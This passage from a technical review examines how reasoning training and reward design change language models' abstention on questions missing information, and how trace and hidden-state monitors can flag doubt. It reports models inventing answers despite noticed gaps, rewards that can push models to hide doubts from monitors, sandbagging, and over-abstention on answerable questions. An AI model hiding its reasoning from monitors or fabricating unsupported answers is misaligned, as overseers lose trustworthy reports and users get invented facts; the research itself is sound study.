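Reasoning length can affect abstention even when training stays fixed. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning traces at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. Higher limits raised its accuracy, but abstention stayed flat on GSM8K-Abstain and fell on UMWP's unanswerable word problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed a similar pattern on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. On the two sets of word problems, it usually stopped by itself, often before 512 tokens, so raising the limit was a weak test of longer reasoning.

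One of s1.1's traces shows how the model uses the extra length. The question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, but doesn't give the ladder's length or the speed of its foot. The model notes early in the trace that the length is missing. It then tries 5 metres because textbooks often use that length, tries others, and works backwards from the four options before answering 6√2 metres per second. Working backwards is a sensible strategy when training rewards only a matching answer, because it sometimes finds the right one.

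*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports a more direct test of reinforcement learning, which found that it made models refuse less often. After standard reinforcement finetuning, the tested models refused to answer fewer than 10% of unanswerable questions in most cases, and some refused about 1%, even though the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

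Newer models show a similar difference. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of six models, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. The instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others, and the reverse was true of the reasoning versions. The odds of a correct answer, divided by the odds of a correct abstention, were about five times as high in the reasoning versions. Reasoning training also makes answers more accurate, which raises this ratio even if abstention doesn't change, so the fivefold figure overstates the harm to abstention.

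### Exceptions to the pattern

OpenAI's o1 is the best-known exception. It abstained on more of Fan and colleagues' school problems than any other model they tested, and on 30.8% of their competition problems, twice GPT-4o's rate. But the later o3-mini abstained on only 23.7% of the school problems and 11.5% of the competition problems. On AbstentionBench, o1's recall was 0.66, slightly below GPT-4o's 0.69. Something in o1's training must have preserved or taught abstention, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to identify it.

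When Kirichenko and colleagues raised o1's "reasoning effort" setting, recall did not change consistently either. On graduate-level science questions, recall was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. On school mathematics, it stayed at 0.95 or 0.96.

Tong and colleagues compared model responses with and without a reasoning trace on 274 problems with a missing premise. They scored each response from 0 for an invented answer to 100 for a clarifying question, with 50 for a plain abstention. Qwen3-235B scored 6.8 with a trace and 12.3 without one, while Qwen-Plus scored 7.5 with a trace and 6.7 without. GPT-5 scored highest at 20.1, so at most about 40% of its responses scored 50 or higher. Most scores were too close to zero for reasoning to lower them much. In the medical test described earlier, GPT-6 Sol abstained slightly more often with reasoning than without.

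Answer-only training may leave intact a model's ability to decline unanswerable problems when prompted. Tong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a reward only for correct answers to complete problems. On UMWP's unanswerable problems, this cut its score on the same 100-point scale from 33.5 to 8.8, which means that at most 18% of its responses abstained or did better. But when the prompt added the "I don't know" instruction, the model declined 74% of the problems, about the same as before this training (73%).

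The answer-only reward changed what the model did by default but barely affected its ability to abstain when invited to. It raised the threshold for abstaining without removing the model's doubt. The 74% is hard to reconcile with the near-zero refusal rates that *The Hallucination Tax* reports under the same kind of instruction. A likely reason is that Tong and colleagues' model first had supervised training on their own synthetic data, so it may have learned to abstain before the answer-only training began. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no such supervised training, improved slightly after answer-only training.

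### Adding underdetermined questions to training

The simplest remedy is to include underdetermined questions in reinforcement learning and reward the model for abstaining on them. *The Hallucination Tax* replaced 10% of the training questions with unanswerable ones from SUM, and Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on UMWP rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Refusals also rose on SelfAware, a non-mathematical dataset, so what the models learned generalized beyond mathematics. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly changed little, though it fell by up to 0.10 on one competition set.

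Tong and colleagues varied the share of such questions over a short training run:

| Share with a missing premise | Score on missing-premise problems | Accuracy on school problems (GSM8K) | Accuracy on competition problems (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

Going from 30% to 50% raised the score on missing premises by nine points and lowered it by about eight on each set of complete problems. The source of the questions mattered too. With the amount of data held fixed, training on problems from Treecut, a program that writes word problems and deletes a needed step, gave a score of only 15.4, compared with 47.4 for SUM's questions and 51.7 for Tong and colleagues' own. Training on one kind of gap evidently doesn't always help a model with others.

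A model that almost never abstains may also learn slowly, because of how the training algorithm works. Gu and colleagues and Tsvilodub and colleagues both used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a question and strengthens those that score above the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

Here rᵢ is a response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight responses to James's incomplete problem give a number, all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that abstains 1% of the time would produce at least one abstention in only about 8% of such groups. At DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's starting rate of 18.6%, about 81% of groups would contain one if the rate were the same for every question. Some developers therefore begin with supervised training on examples of abstention.

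### Judge-Then-Solve

Gu and colleagues' Judge-Then-Solve makes a model decide whether a question can be answered before trying to solve it. The trace must open with a block that lists what the question provides, checks for missing information, and ends with the word ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE. On James's incomplete problem, the block would list three sprints and three sessions, note that the sprint length is missing, and end with UNANSWERABLE. The trace must then end there, and the final answer must explain why the question can't be answered.

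Training starts with 1,091 example responses in this format. GPT-5.2 wrote them after being told whether each question was answerable. Reinforcement learning follows, with a total reward of

R = R_format + R_consistency + R_task + R_length

The format term is 1 if the response contains a valid block and the model follows it. The consistency term is 1 if the final answer matches the verdict. The task term is the rule from the start of this section, and it applies only if the format and consistency terms are both 1. The length term, between −0.1 and 0.1, applies only to failures. It favours shorter responses when the model should have abstained and longer ones when it got a complete problem wrong.

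Gu and colleagues also trained the same two models with the task reward alone and tested intermediate versions. The table shows the share of underdetermined questions on which the model never detected the gap, along with its abstention at detection (A@D).

| Training | DeepSeek: undetected | DeepSeek: A@D | Qwen3: undetected | Qwen3: A@D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 41.1% | 47.1% | 40.0% |
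| Task reward alone | 35.3% | 81.4% | 30.6% | 91.7% |
| Supervised stage, task reward and length term | 32.1% | 90.0% | 22.0% | 88.7% |
| Judge-Then-Solve without the length term | 19.5% | 99.1% | 29.7% | 96.4% |
| Full Judge-Then-Solve | 11.3% | 99.8% | 27.1% | 99.3% |

The paper reports Qwen3's detection rate under the task reward alone as 77.8% in its text, the figure quoted earlier, but as 69.4% in its results table. The 30.6% above is based on the table, whose detection and abstention rates also reproduce the reported 91.7%.

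The full method almost eliminated cases in which a model detected that information was missing and answered anyway. These fell from 267 to 2 per 1,000 questions for the DeepSeek model and from 318 to 5 for Qwen3. In nearly all the remaining failures, the model did not detect the gap. Qwen3 still answered about 271 of every 1,000 underdetermined questions this way.

The task reward alone, without the special format, produced most of the rise in abstention at detection: about two thirds for the DeepSeek model and nearly nine tenths for Qwen3. Prompting the untrained models to start by checking for gaps brought them to 93.3% and 90.4%. The format seems to have added roughly the last eight or nine points, judging by the versions with and without it, but those versions also differ in the length term.

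Those last points follow almost directly from the rules. In ordinary reasoning, a model can detect a gap at step 2 and still reason its way to an assumption by step 50. Under Judge-Then-Solve, a model that concludes UNANSWERABLE has no further steps to do this, and it loses reward if its final answer contradicts the verdict. A figure near 100% mainly shows that the models learned to follow the procedure. This is useful because the procedure prevents unsupported answers, but it isn't evidence that the models became better at weighing a doubt against the tendency to answer.

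Abstention at detection also leaves out the gaps that a model misses. For Qwen3, the version without the verdict format detected more gaps than the full method (78.0% against 72.9%), so its overall abstention rate was only about three points lower (69.2% against 72.4%). Gu and colleagues trained each version once, so a difference this small could be due to chance. The format helped the DeepSeek model much more, raising overall abstention from 61.1% to 88.5%.

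### The cost on complete questions

Judge-Then-Solve also made the models decline some questions they could have answered. The share of complete questions they answered fell from 100% to 92.4% for the DeepSeek model and to 94.7% for Qwen3. The reported rate of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3.

The true drop in accuracy on complete questions may be about twice as large. Gu and colleagues say they set abstentions aside before judging correctness. One intermediate version of Qwen3 has a correct rate of 89.0% but an answer rate of 76.8%, which would be impossible if both were percentages of all the questions. If the correct rate covers only the questions a model answered, then after training the DeepSeek model correctly answered about 80% of all complete questions (0.924 × 0.868), and Qwen3 about 88%.

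Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users leave out necessary information. If 50 of every 1,000 questions were underdetermined, the DeepSeek model would correctly abstain on about 44 of them, compared with 9 before training, and would wrongly decline about 72 of the 950 complete questions. If half of all questions were underdetermined, it would correctly abstain on about 442 and wrongly decline about 38. Gu and colleagues argue that in fields such as medicine, a false abstention does less harm than an unsupported answer. This is plausible for questions about drug doses, but less so for homework questions.

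As a side effect, training with the task reward alone reduced unproductive hesitation, such as repeating a worry without making progress, by 28% and 40% in the two models on hard but answerable competition problems. The number of problems they solved in at least one of eight attempts hardly changed, rising by two and five out of 450. With less habitual "wait" and "hmm", the doubts that remain should be more informative.

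### SURE: a penalty for reasoning on after the gap

Tsvilodub and colleagues' reward, which they call SURE, doesn't require a verdict. It penalises a trace for continuing after it has mentioned missing information:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here acc is 1 if the model correctly answers a complete problem or abstains on an underdetermined one, and 0 otherwise. The trace has n sentences, and sentence k is the first that a judge model marks as mentioning missing information. If James's problem lacks the sprint length and the model notes this in sentence 20, it earns 0.9 for abstaining after sentence 25 but only 0.6 for abstaining after sentence 100.

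The researchers fine-tuned four reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the warning prompt described earlier. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. Abstention recall rose by 0.175 on average, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. Traces on unanswerable questions shrank from 1,261 to 591 tokens. A simpler reward, which subtracted a small amount for each token over a limit, cut the traces to 243 tokens but lowered accuracy by 0.09.

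Training with a reward for accuracy alone, which also rewarded correct abstentions, improved abstention too, so the penalty for continuing doesn't seem to be what improved it. On AbstentionBench questions other than false-premise and subjective ones, three of the models abstained correctly 69% of the time before training, 77% after SURE and 85% after the accuracy-only reward. SURE's advantages were shorter traces and slightly better accuracy on answerable questions, but a SURE-trained Qwen3-4B still declined 18% of the answerable questions in one held-out test.

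### ACA-RL: different rewards for different replies

Both of these methods treat abstention as the right response to a gap. ACA-RL (Ask-Condition-Abstain Reinforcement Learning), which Tong and colleagues published in August 2026, distinguishes between more and less helpful replies. For James's incomplete problem, the rewards would be:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks how long each sprint is | 1.0 |
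| Gives 9s, where s is the sprint length | 0.6 |
| Says that information is missing and stops | 0.3 |
| States an assumed length and gives a number | −0.3 |
| Gives a number without comment | −1.0 |

Tong and colleagues penalize a wrong guess more heavily than Gu and colleagues do. They don't specify a separate penalty for asking about a complete problem. If asking then scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1, asking has the higher expected score when u > c/(2 + c). For a model that would certainly solve the complete version (c = 1), the threshold is 1/3, half the threshold under Gu and colleagues' rule.

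To make the training questions, a language model turned each complete problem into a graph showing which conditions the solution depends on. It then removed or altered one condition on the path to the answer and rewrote the problem to read naturally. This produced 120,000 problems with a record of what each one lacked. The automatic check for whether a problem was unanswerable was 93% accurate when compared with human labels on 556 separate candidates.

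Tong and colleagues compared ACA-RL with answer-only training and with a method that rewards only "I don't know" on unanswerable problems. On their 274 test problems, Qwen3-8B scored 8.7 after answer-only training, 48.7 after training to say "I don't know" and 51.7 after ACA-RL. For Qwen3-14B, the scores were 5.3, 49.4 and 57.2. ACA-RL also reduced accuracy less on complete school problems, where Qwen3-8B got 93.9% right after answer-only training, 88.0% after training to say "I don't know" and 91.5% after ACA-RL.

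Different behaviours can produce the same average score. A model that always abstained would score 50, and so would one that asked a question half the time and invented an answer the other half. In the training records, abstention appears early and questions and conditional answers become more common later, so the models did move towards the more helpful replies. However, the test uses the same categories as the reward, and language models sorted the replies in both. Qwen3-8B's three-point advantage could partly come from learning to satisfy that kind of judge.

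### Whether a trained trace still shows what the model recognised

Each of these rewards also affects what a model gains by mentioning a gap. The table compares three responses to an underdetermined question. For SURE, the assumption is that any mention of the gap comes in sentence 20, an abstention five sentences later and a definite answer after sentence 100.

| Response | Judge-Then-Solve | SURE | ACA-RL |
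|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the gap and abstains | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Mentions the gap and gives a number anyway | About 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Gives a number without mentioning the gap | About 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

All three rewards are highest for abstaining, but they differ in how they score a model that gives a number anyway. Under Judge-Then-Solve, such a response loses its consistency point if it declares the question unanswerable, but keeps it if it declares the question answerable and invents a length. SURE penalises only traces that mention missing information, so a model scores higher by leaving its doubt out. Both rewards could therefore make some visible mismatches silent. ACA-RL does the opposite, because it gives a response 0.7 more for stating its assumption than for hiding it.

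It isn't known how far models exploit this. Tsvilodub and colleagues recognised that a model could raise its SURE reward by mentioning the gap later. They found that the 4-billion-parameter models first mentioned it at about the same point as before training, and the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned it earlier. They don't report how many traces mention the gap at all, so their results don't rule out that some doubts disappeared. Detection went up in Gu and colleagues' experiments, which is evidence against widespread suppression, but models could still suppress doubts on some questions while detecting more gaps on others.

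Judge-Then-Solve discourages a model from correcting an early verdict when it notices a gap late. Suppose the missing sprint length matters only at the sixth step of a long problem, and the model has already declared the problem answerable. If it then abstains, it loses the consistency point and can't earn the task reward, for a total of 1, whereas inventing a length earns about 2.

The verdict also differs from an unprompted doubt because the format requires a check on every question. This makes it closer to an answer to a direct question, and it shows what the model can recognise when made to look. The DeepSeek model's detection rate rose from 45.3% to 88.7%. Some of the new detections may be gaps that the model had always registered but never wrote down, while others may be gaps it found only because the format made it list what the problem provided.

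Gu and colleagues offer some evidence about the model's uncertainty by measuring the entropy of its next-token probabilities. On underdetermined questions, average entropy was 0.36 before Judge-Then-Solve training and 0.63 after, with peaks at words that named what was missing. On the question about points on a circle, the trained model's entropy rose where it discussed how the points were chosen and which distance to use. The researchers conclude that training preserved uncertainty about the missing premises. But the trained and untrained models wrote different kinds of text. A list of things a problem might have specified is less predictable than a standard calculation, so entropy would probably differ even if both models had detected the same gaps.

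Probes could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would take the questions whose gaps the model detected only after training and probe the untrained model's hidden states at the end of each prompt. If a probe could already distinguish those questions from their complete versions, training probably taught the model to report gaps that its hidden states already encoded. If the probe did no better than chance, the model more likely learned to find the gaps during training. Probing the trained model in the same way would show whether the underdetermined questions it labels answerable still leave a signal in its hidden states.

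## Monitors that act on visible doubt

Developers can also add a monitor without changing the model. When James's problem omits the sprint length, the monitor searches the trace for a statement that something is missing. If it finds one and the model is about to answer "540 metres" anyway, the monitor can make the model abstain or ask how long the sprints are, or it can deliver the answer with a warning that the length is an assumption.

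A monitor that reads reasoning traces can act only on doubts that the model writes down. Most of the unsupported answers that Gu and colleagues counted in their two untrained models came without a written doubt, so even a monitor that caught every written doubt would miss them. In practice, a monitor would also raise false alarms on complete questions.

### The case for reading traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) makes the general case for reading traces, mainly to catch models that intend to misbehave.

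Korbak and colleagues base their argument on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. As a transformer processes a token, information moves only up through the layers, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it. The model therefore has to use the trace as working memory for any task that takes enough successive steps. They call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to write down reasoning even when the model could manage without it.

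Whether a trace mentions the missing length in James's problem seems to depend mostly on the model's propensity to think out loud. Probes can often separate complete from incomplete problems at the end of the prompt, so the model can register many gaps without writing a trace. Korbak and colleagues don't consider this propensity robust. They warn that if a task doesn't require thinking out loud, an innocent-looking trace is not strong evidence that nothing is wrong. The necessity of thinking out loud matters more in a long problem where the gap appears only at the sixth step. A trace monitor should therefore do best on gaps that take work to find and worst on those a model can fill without written reasoning.

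Traces are also incomplete records, as the hint test showed, and future models may do more of their reasoning in hidden states. Training that rewards or penalises the content of traces can make them less informative. Korbak and colleagues also worry that models may learn to hide their reasoning on purpose. That is less of a concern here, since a model has little to gain from hiding that it noticed a missing sprint length, unless its training penalised mentioning it.

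*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) introduced ways to measure this. A follow-up, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026), released most of the test data and explained the choice to measure monitorability rather than faithfulness. A trace is monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict some property of the model's behaviour. In the follow-up's example, a model does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the trace. Likewise, a monitor that sees James's question as well as the trace can spot an invented 60 even if the trace never mentions a gap.

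Some of OpenAI's tests change the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the response. Suppose a model answers "900 metres" in 3 of 30 attempts at James's complete problem and in 12 of 30 attempts without the sprint length. The estimated effect of removing the length is

TE = p₁ − p₀ = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3

where p₁ is the rate of that answer after the change and p₀ the rate before it. About a quarter of the 900s after the change (0.1/0.4) would probably have occurred anyway. A monitor that blames the missing length for all of them is wrong about that quarter. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) raises this problem with one of OpenAI's metrics. A higher score on it doesn't necessarily mean that the monitor has become better at detecting the responses that the change caused.

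Another problem is that OpenAI's original method kept cases where the estimated effect was above zero only by chance, which happens about half the time when a change has no effect. In a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, so they were scoring the monitor largely on noise. They now use 60% of the attempts to select cases with a clear effect and score the monitor on the remaining attempts.

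### How often a flag would be right

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of users' questions are underdetermined, and that a monitor flags half of these and 5% of the complete ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it correctly flags 25 of the 50 underdetermined ones and wrongly flags about 47 of the 950 complete ones. Only about 34% of its flags are right. The general formula is

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

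where b is the share of questions that are underdetermined, s is the share of those that the monitor flags, and f is the share of complete questions that it flags. The table varies these illustrative figures.

| Underdetermined questions (b) | Share of them flagged (s) | Complete questions flagged (f) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 71% |
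| 50% | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 51% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 50% | 12% | 18% |

The same monitor's flags are correct 91% of the time on a benchmark where half the questions are underdetermined, but only 34% of the time where 5% are. Precision depends on b and on the ratio of s to f, so doubling the catches raises precision exactly as much as halving the false flags. But a monitor that already catches half the gaps can at most double its catches, while its false flags could fall much further. As calculated earlier, a judge that checks every sentence for doubt can flag nearly every long trace. In that case s and f are almost equal, so a flag provides almost no information.

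A catch rate of 50% is close to the detection rates of 45% and 53% in Gu and colleagues' two untrained models. The DeepSeek model already abstained after 41% of its detections, so it would have declined about 10 of the 25 correctly flagged questions without the monitor. A monitor that turns every flag into an abstention would therefore prevent about 15 unsupported answers and withhold answers to about 47 complete questions. That is worthwhile only if preventing an unsupported answer matters more than three times as much as answering a complete question.

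An unnecessary warning does much less harm. Adding "this assumes 60-metre sprints" to a correct answer only makes it a line longer, even if the user did give that length. A clarifying question falls in between, because it delays the answer but doesn't withhold it. Korbak and colleagues argue similarly that a monitor for misbehaviour can be useful despite many false alarms if it is easy to have the model try again.

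### Rebuilding the question from the trace

In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor that doesn't need the trace to express doubt. They treat an unsupported answer as an answer to a different question from the user's. Their method, Trace Inversion, gives a language model only the trace and has it reconstruct the question. If the trace for the question about James calculates 3 × 3 × 60, the reconstruction should mention 60-metre sprints, which the original question does not.

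Three checks then compare the two versions. The first uses numerical summaries of the sentences to measure how similar the versions are in meaning. The second uses a language model to compare their intent and context. The third uses Granite Guardian, a model built to detect risks such as unsupported text, to judge whether the original supports the reconstruction. The system abstains if at least two checks find a mismatch.

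In one example, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't give the answer. The question reconstructed from the trace of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, was who is *more likely* to be uncomfortable. The model had replaced a question about these two people with one about a stereotype. The similarity measure did not detect this small change in wording, but Granite Guardian did.

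Trace Inversion did better than five other methods in 33 of 36 combinations of four models and nine datasets. Methods were scored on how often they correctly decided whether to abstain, and abstaining was correct whenever the model's answer would be wrong. Only three of the datasets include unanswerable questions, so much of the result concerns ordinary mistakes. On one of those three, the UMWP word problems, Trace Inversion decided correctly 76 to 81% of the time. For phi-4, it scored 76%, compared with 52% for the next best method.

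These scores combine missed gaps and false alarms. Trace Inversion averages 78% on UMWP. If it were equally accurate on underdetermined and answerable questions, it would wrongly reject 22% of the sound answers. With 5% of questions underdetermined, only about 16% of its rejections would be right, leaving ordinary mistakes aside. Trace Inversion also takes extra calls to a language model for every question.

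The reconstruction may sometimes miss the assumption, too. Traces often begin by restating the question, so a model reconstructing it could copy that opening and overlook the 60 that appears later. For a problem like James's, comparing the numbers in the question with those in the trace might work as well and take almost no compute, though it wouldn't help with the cab.

### Training a model to mark its doubt

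A monitor can detect a model's doubts more easily if the model marks them in a standard way. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a fixed marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. The rewards were 5 for a correct answer without the marker, 3.5 for a correct answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Using the marker more than twice incurred an extra penalty.

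If p is the chance that the answer is correct, the average rewards are

without the marker: 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2

with the marker: 3.5p

Writing the marker raises the expected reward when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. The reward penalizes omitting the marker when a mistake is likely, and the smaller penalty for a needless marker keeps the model from using it everywhere.

Guo and colleagues then used the marker, together with a probe on nearby hidden states, to decide when to search for documents. After training, this system ran a search for 88.2% of the questions that the model answered wrongly, up from 15.1% before training. The share of searches that followed a wrong answer rose from 53.5% to 83.2%. The marker appeared throughout the responses, so a system could often act before the model had settled on an answer.

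Other rates that Guo and colleagues report imply that the system also fired on roughly a quarter of correct answers. An unnecessary search does little harm, but a model that declined a quarter of the questions it can answer would be much less useful.

The questions tested factual knowledge, and none of the rewards depended on whether a question was underdetermined. Like answer confidence, the marker therefore doesn't distinguish a hard question from one that lacks information. The difference matters because a search can supply a forgotten fact, but no document contains the length of James's sprints. To adapt the method, a developer would need training questions with known gaps and a separate marker for missing information.

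### Interrupting the trace

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that reads hidden states instead of written doubts. At breaks in the trace, such as the word "wait", a probe estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the system adds the stern reminder described earlier and ends the reasoning early. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable problems and how often it solved complete ones, without and with the monitor.

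| Model | SUM: abstained | SUM: solved | UMWP: abstained | UMWP: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% | 30.7% → 54.7% | 77.7% → 77.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% | 47.7% → 77.3% | 90.3% → 90.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% | 49.7% → 60.3% | 90.0% → 89.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% | 80.0% → 87.3% | 94.3% → 93.7% |
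| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% | 82.3% → 92.7% | 94.3% → 92.5% |

The extra abstentions were mostly well founded. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's abstentions on SUM rose by 53 percentage points, and its correct explanations of what was wrong with the problem rose by 42. If the model had only learned to say "I don't know" more often, it would not have explained so many of the flaws.

Accuracy on complete problems drops only slightly, by at most 2.5 points, but this drop doesn't include every false alarm. Without the monitor, R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 38% of SUM's complete problems wrong, and if the monitor made it abstain on those, its accuracy wouldn't change. The user would often be better off without the wrong answer, but would be wrongly told that the problem lacked information.

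Liu and colleagues also tried triggers that need no access to hidden states. In the simplest, the system asked the model for an answer at each break and stepped in as soon as the reply was "I don't know". This raised abstention on SUM to 53.1% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 67.3% for Qwen3-8B, which is most of the gain from the hidden-state probe. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, abstention reached only 41.6%, compared with 73.9% with the probe. Waiting for three such replies in a row was less effective in all three models.

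It is less clear how much of the improvement required a monitor. Without one, Gu and colleagues raised abstention in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by 34 percentage points by instructing the model to check first for missing information. Liu and colleagues' system raised it by 37 points in the same model on SUM. The questions and instructions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would be to give the same stern reminder with every question and check whether the probe improves on that.

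Kamiński and colleagues ran a similar comparison on single questions. They trained a probe on some kinds of unanswerable question and tested it on another, replacing the model's reply with an abstention whenever the probe gave a probability above 0.5 that the question was unanswerable. They counted a response as correct if it abstained on an unanswerable question or gave the right answer to an answerable one. Four models were correct 32 to 43% of the time without the probe and 52 to 61% with it. A one-line instruction to abstain when appropriate did better, at 58 to 66%.

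The probe's cutoff was the main problem. In the two models Kamiński and colleagues examined more closely, the probe fired on 94 to 99% of mathematics problems and on none of the SQuAD questions, although it usually ranked questions within each dataset better than chance. Across all the datasets, Qwen3.5-9B with the probe abstained on 86% of unanswerable questions but also on 64% of answerable ones. If 5% of questions were unanswerable, only about 7% of its abstentions would be right. Wagner's gated instruction to challenge false premises avoided part of this problem by selecting a fixed share of questions instead of using a fixed cutoff.

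### Asking at the right moment

In a conversation, a monitor can do better than abstain by asking the user for what is missing. Kamiński and colleagues tested this in conversations where the user gave information piece by piece. Probes trained on single questions had transferred poorly to these conversations. On average, they indicated that the user had said enough one or two messages too early, so a monitor based on them would have stopped asking too soon.

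The researchers therefore trained new probes on other conversations from the same collection. When a probe rated the task as incomplete, a fixed prompt made the model ask one question about the most important missing detail. A simulated user replied with a detail it had not yet revealed, or said it had nothing to add.

One conversation is about a problem in which Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, gives away a quarter and sells the rest for $2 each, which raises $108. The user first mentions only the 6 trays. The probe estimates a 0.995 probability that information is missing, and the model asks how many muffins each tray holds. After the user answers, the probability is 0.79, and the model asks for the price. Once the user gives the price, the probability drops to 0.35, so the monitor lets the model answer, even though the user hasn't said that Maria gave some muffins away. The model answers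 $144, then corrects this to $108 when the user adds the missing detail.

The table shows the share of conversations that succeeded. In the last three rows, the same clarifying prompt appeared at times the researchers chose without using a probe.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying as usual | 76% | 60% | 51% | 81% |
| Instruction to ask when unsure | 76% | 81% | 46% | 77% |
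| Recap of all the user's messages before the final answer | 84% | 83% | 63% | 86% |
| Asking when the probe fires | 69% | 68% | 58% | 85% |
| Asking whenever information is really missing | 72% | 68% | 66% | 86% |
| Asking at random, equally often | 51% | 54% | 30% | 58% |
| Asking until the user has nothing left to reveal | 82% | 72% | 75% | 92% |

The probe was good at choosing when to ask. Information was missing in 74 to 88% of the cases where it fired, compared with 54 to 58% when the system asked at random, and the probe detected 68 to 90% of the incomplete turns. But it clearly improved on the usual replies in only two models and made Qwen3.5-9B worse. The recap, which needs no probe, did at least as well in every model.

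The table shows that better detection would have added little. Even with perfect detection of missing information, Qwen3.5-9B did worse than when it replied as usual. Most of the probe's misses were harmless because the model usually revised a premature answer once it had the remaining details, as it did with Maria's muffins. The bigger difficulty came after a flag. In 62 to 77% of conversations, the model asked at least one question that the user's hidden details couldn't answer. Even after a useful reply, the model must combine it correctly with everything said earlier, and the recap helps with this.

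The test also favours replying as usual. The simulated user eventually reveals every detail whether or not the model asks, so asking often only gets the detail sooner. Someone who asks about James's weekly distance in a single message won't add the sprint length unless the model asks for it or the answer looks wrong. Asking could help much more in that situation, but the test doesn't measure this.

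However, the probes' precision of 74 to 88% depends on more than half of the turns being incomplete. If 5% of turns were incomplete, only about 11 to 23% of the turns the probes flagged would be incomplete. This estimate takes the random method's precision as the original share of incomplete turns. Kamiński and colleagues advise against deploying their monitors as a safeguard because the monitors don't beat simple prompts.

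### Who can read the signal

All of these designs need access to the trace or the hidden states, and users of closed models often have neither. OpenAI, for example, keeps GPT-5.5's full trace private, so only OpenAI can run a monitor on it. Users get a summary, which could easily omit a single sentence about a missing sprint length. They can still ask the model whether anything is missing, or check the answer for numbers they never supplied.

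Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show traces to users, who could then report problems. They made no recommendation, because publishing traces would also give companies legal or reputational reasons to train the traces to look safe. OpenAI reports overall monitorability scores in the safety documents for its reasoning models. These scores give outsiders some idea of how informative the traces are in general, but don't show whether the model doubted a particular answer.

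Developers may also come to rely less on what a model writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates hidden states into text. One language model describes a hidden state, and another tries to rebuild it from that description alone. The researchers train the two together, without labelled examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a less technical account, contrasts the tool with older ones such as sparse autoencoders, whose complex outputs researchers still have to interpret.

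A description of the hidden state is attractive because it might name the missing premise. A probe on James's incomplete problem gives a single score, which could reflect the shorter text or a general reluctance to answer. A description that mentioned an unknown sprint length would be much more specific, and a monitor could turn it into a question for the user. But another language model writes the description and could add a plausible detail that the hidden state doesn't contain. Researchers would need to compare descriptions of complete and incomplete problems to find out how often that happens.
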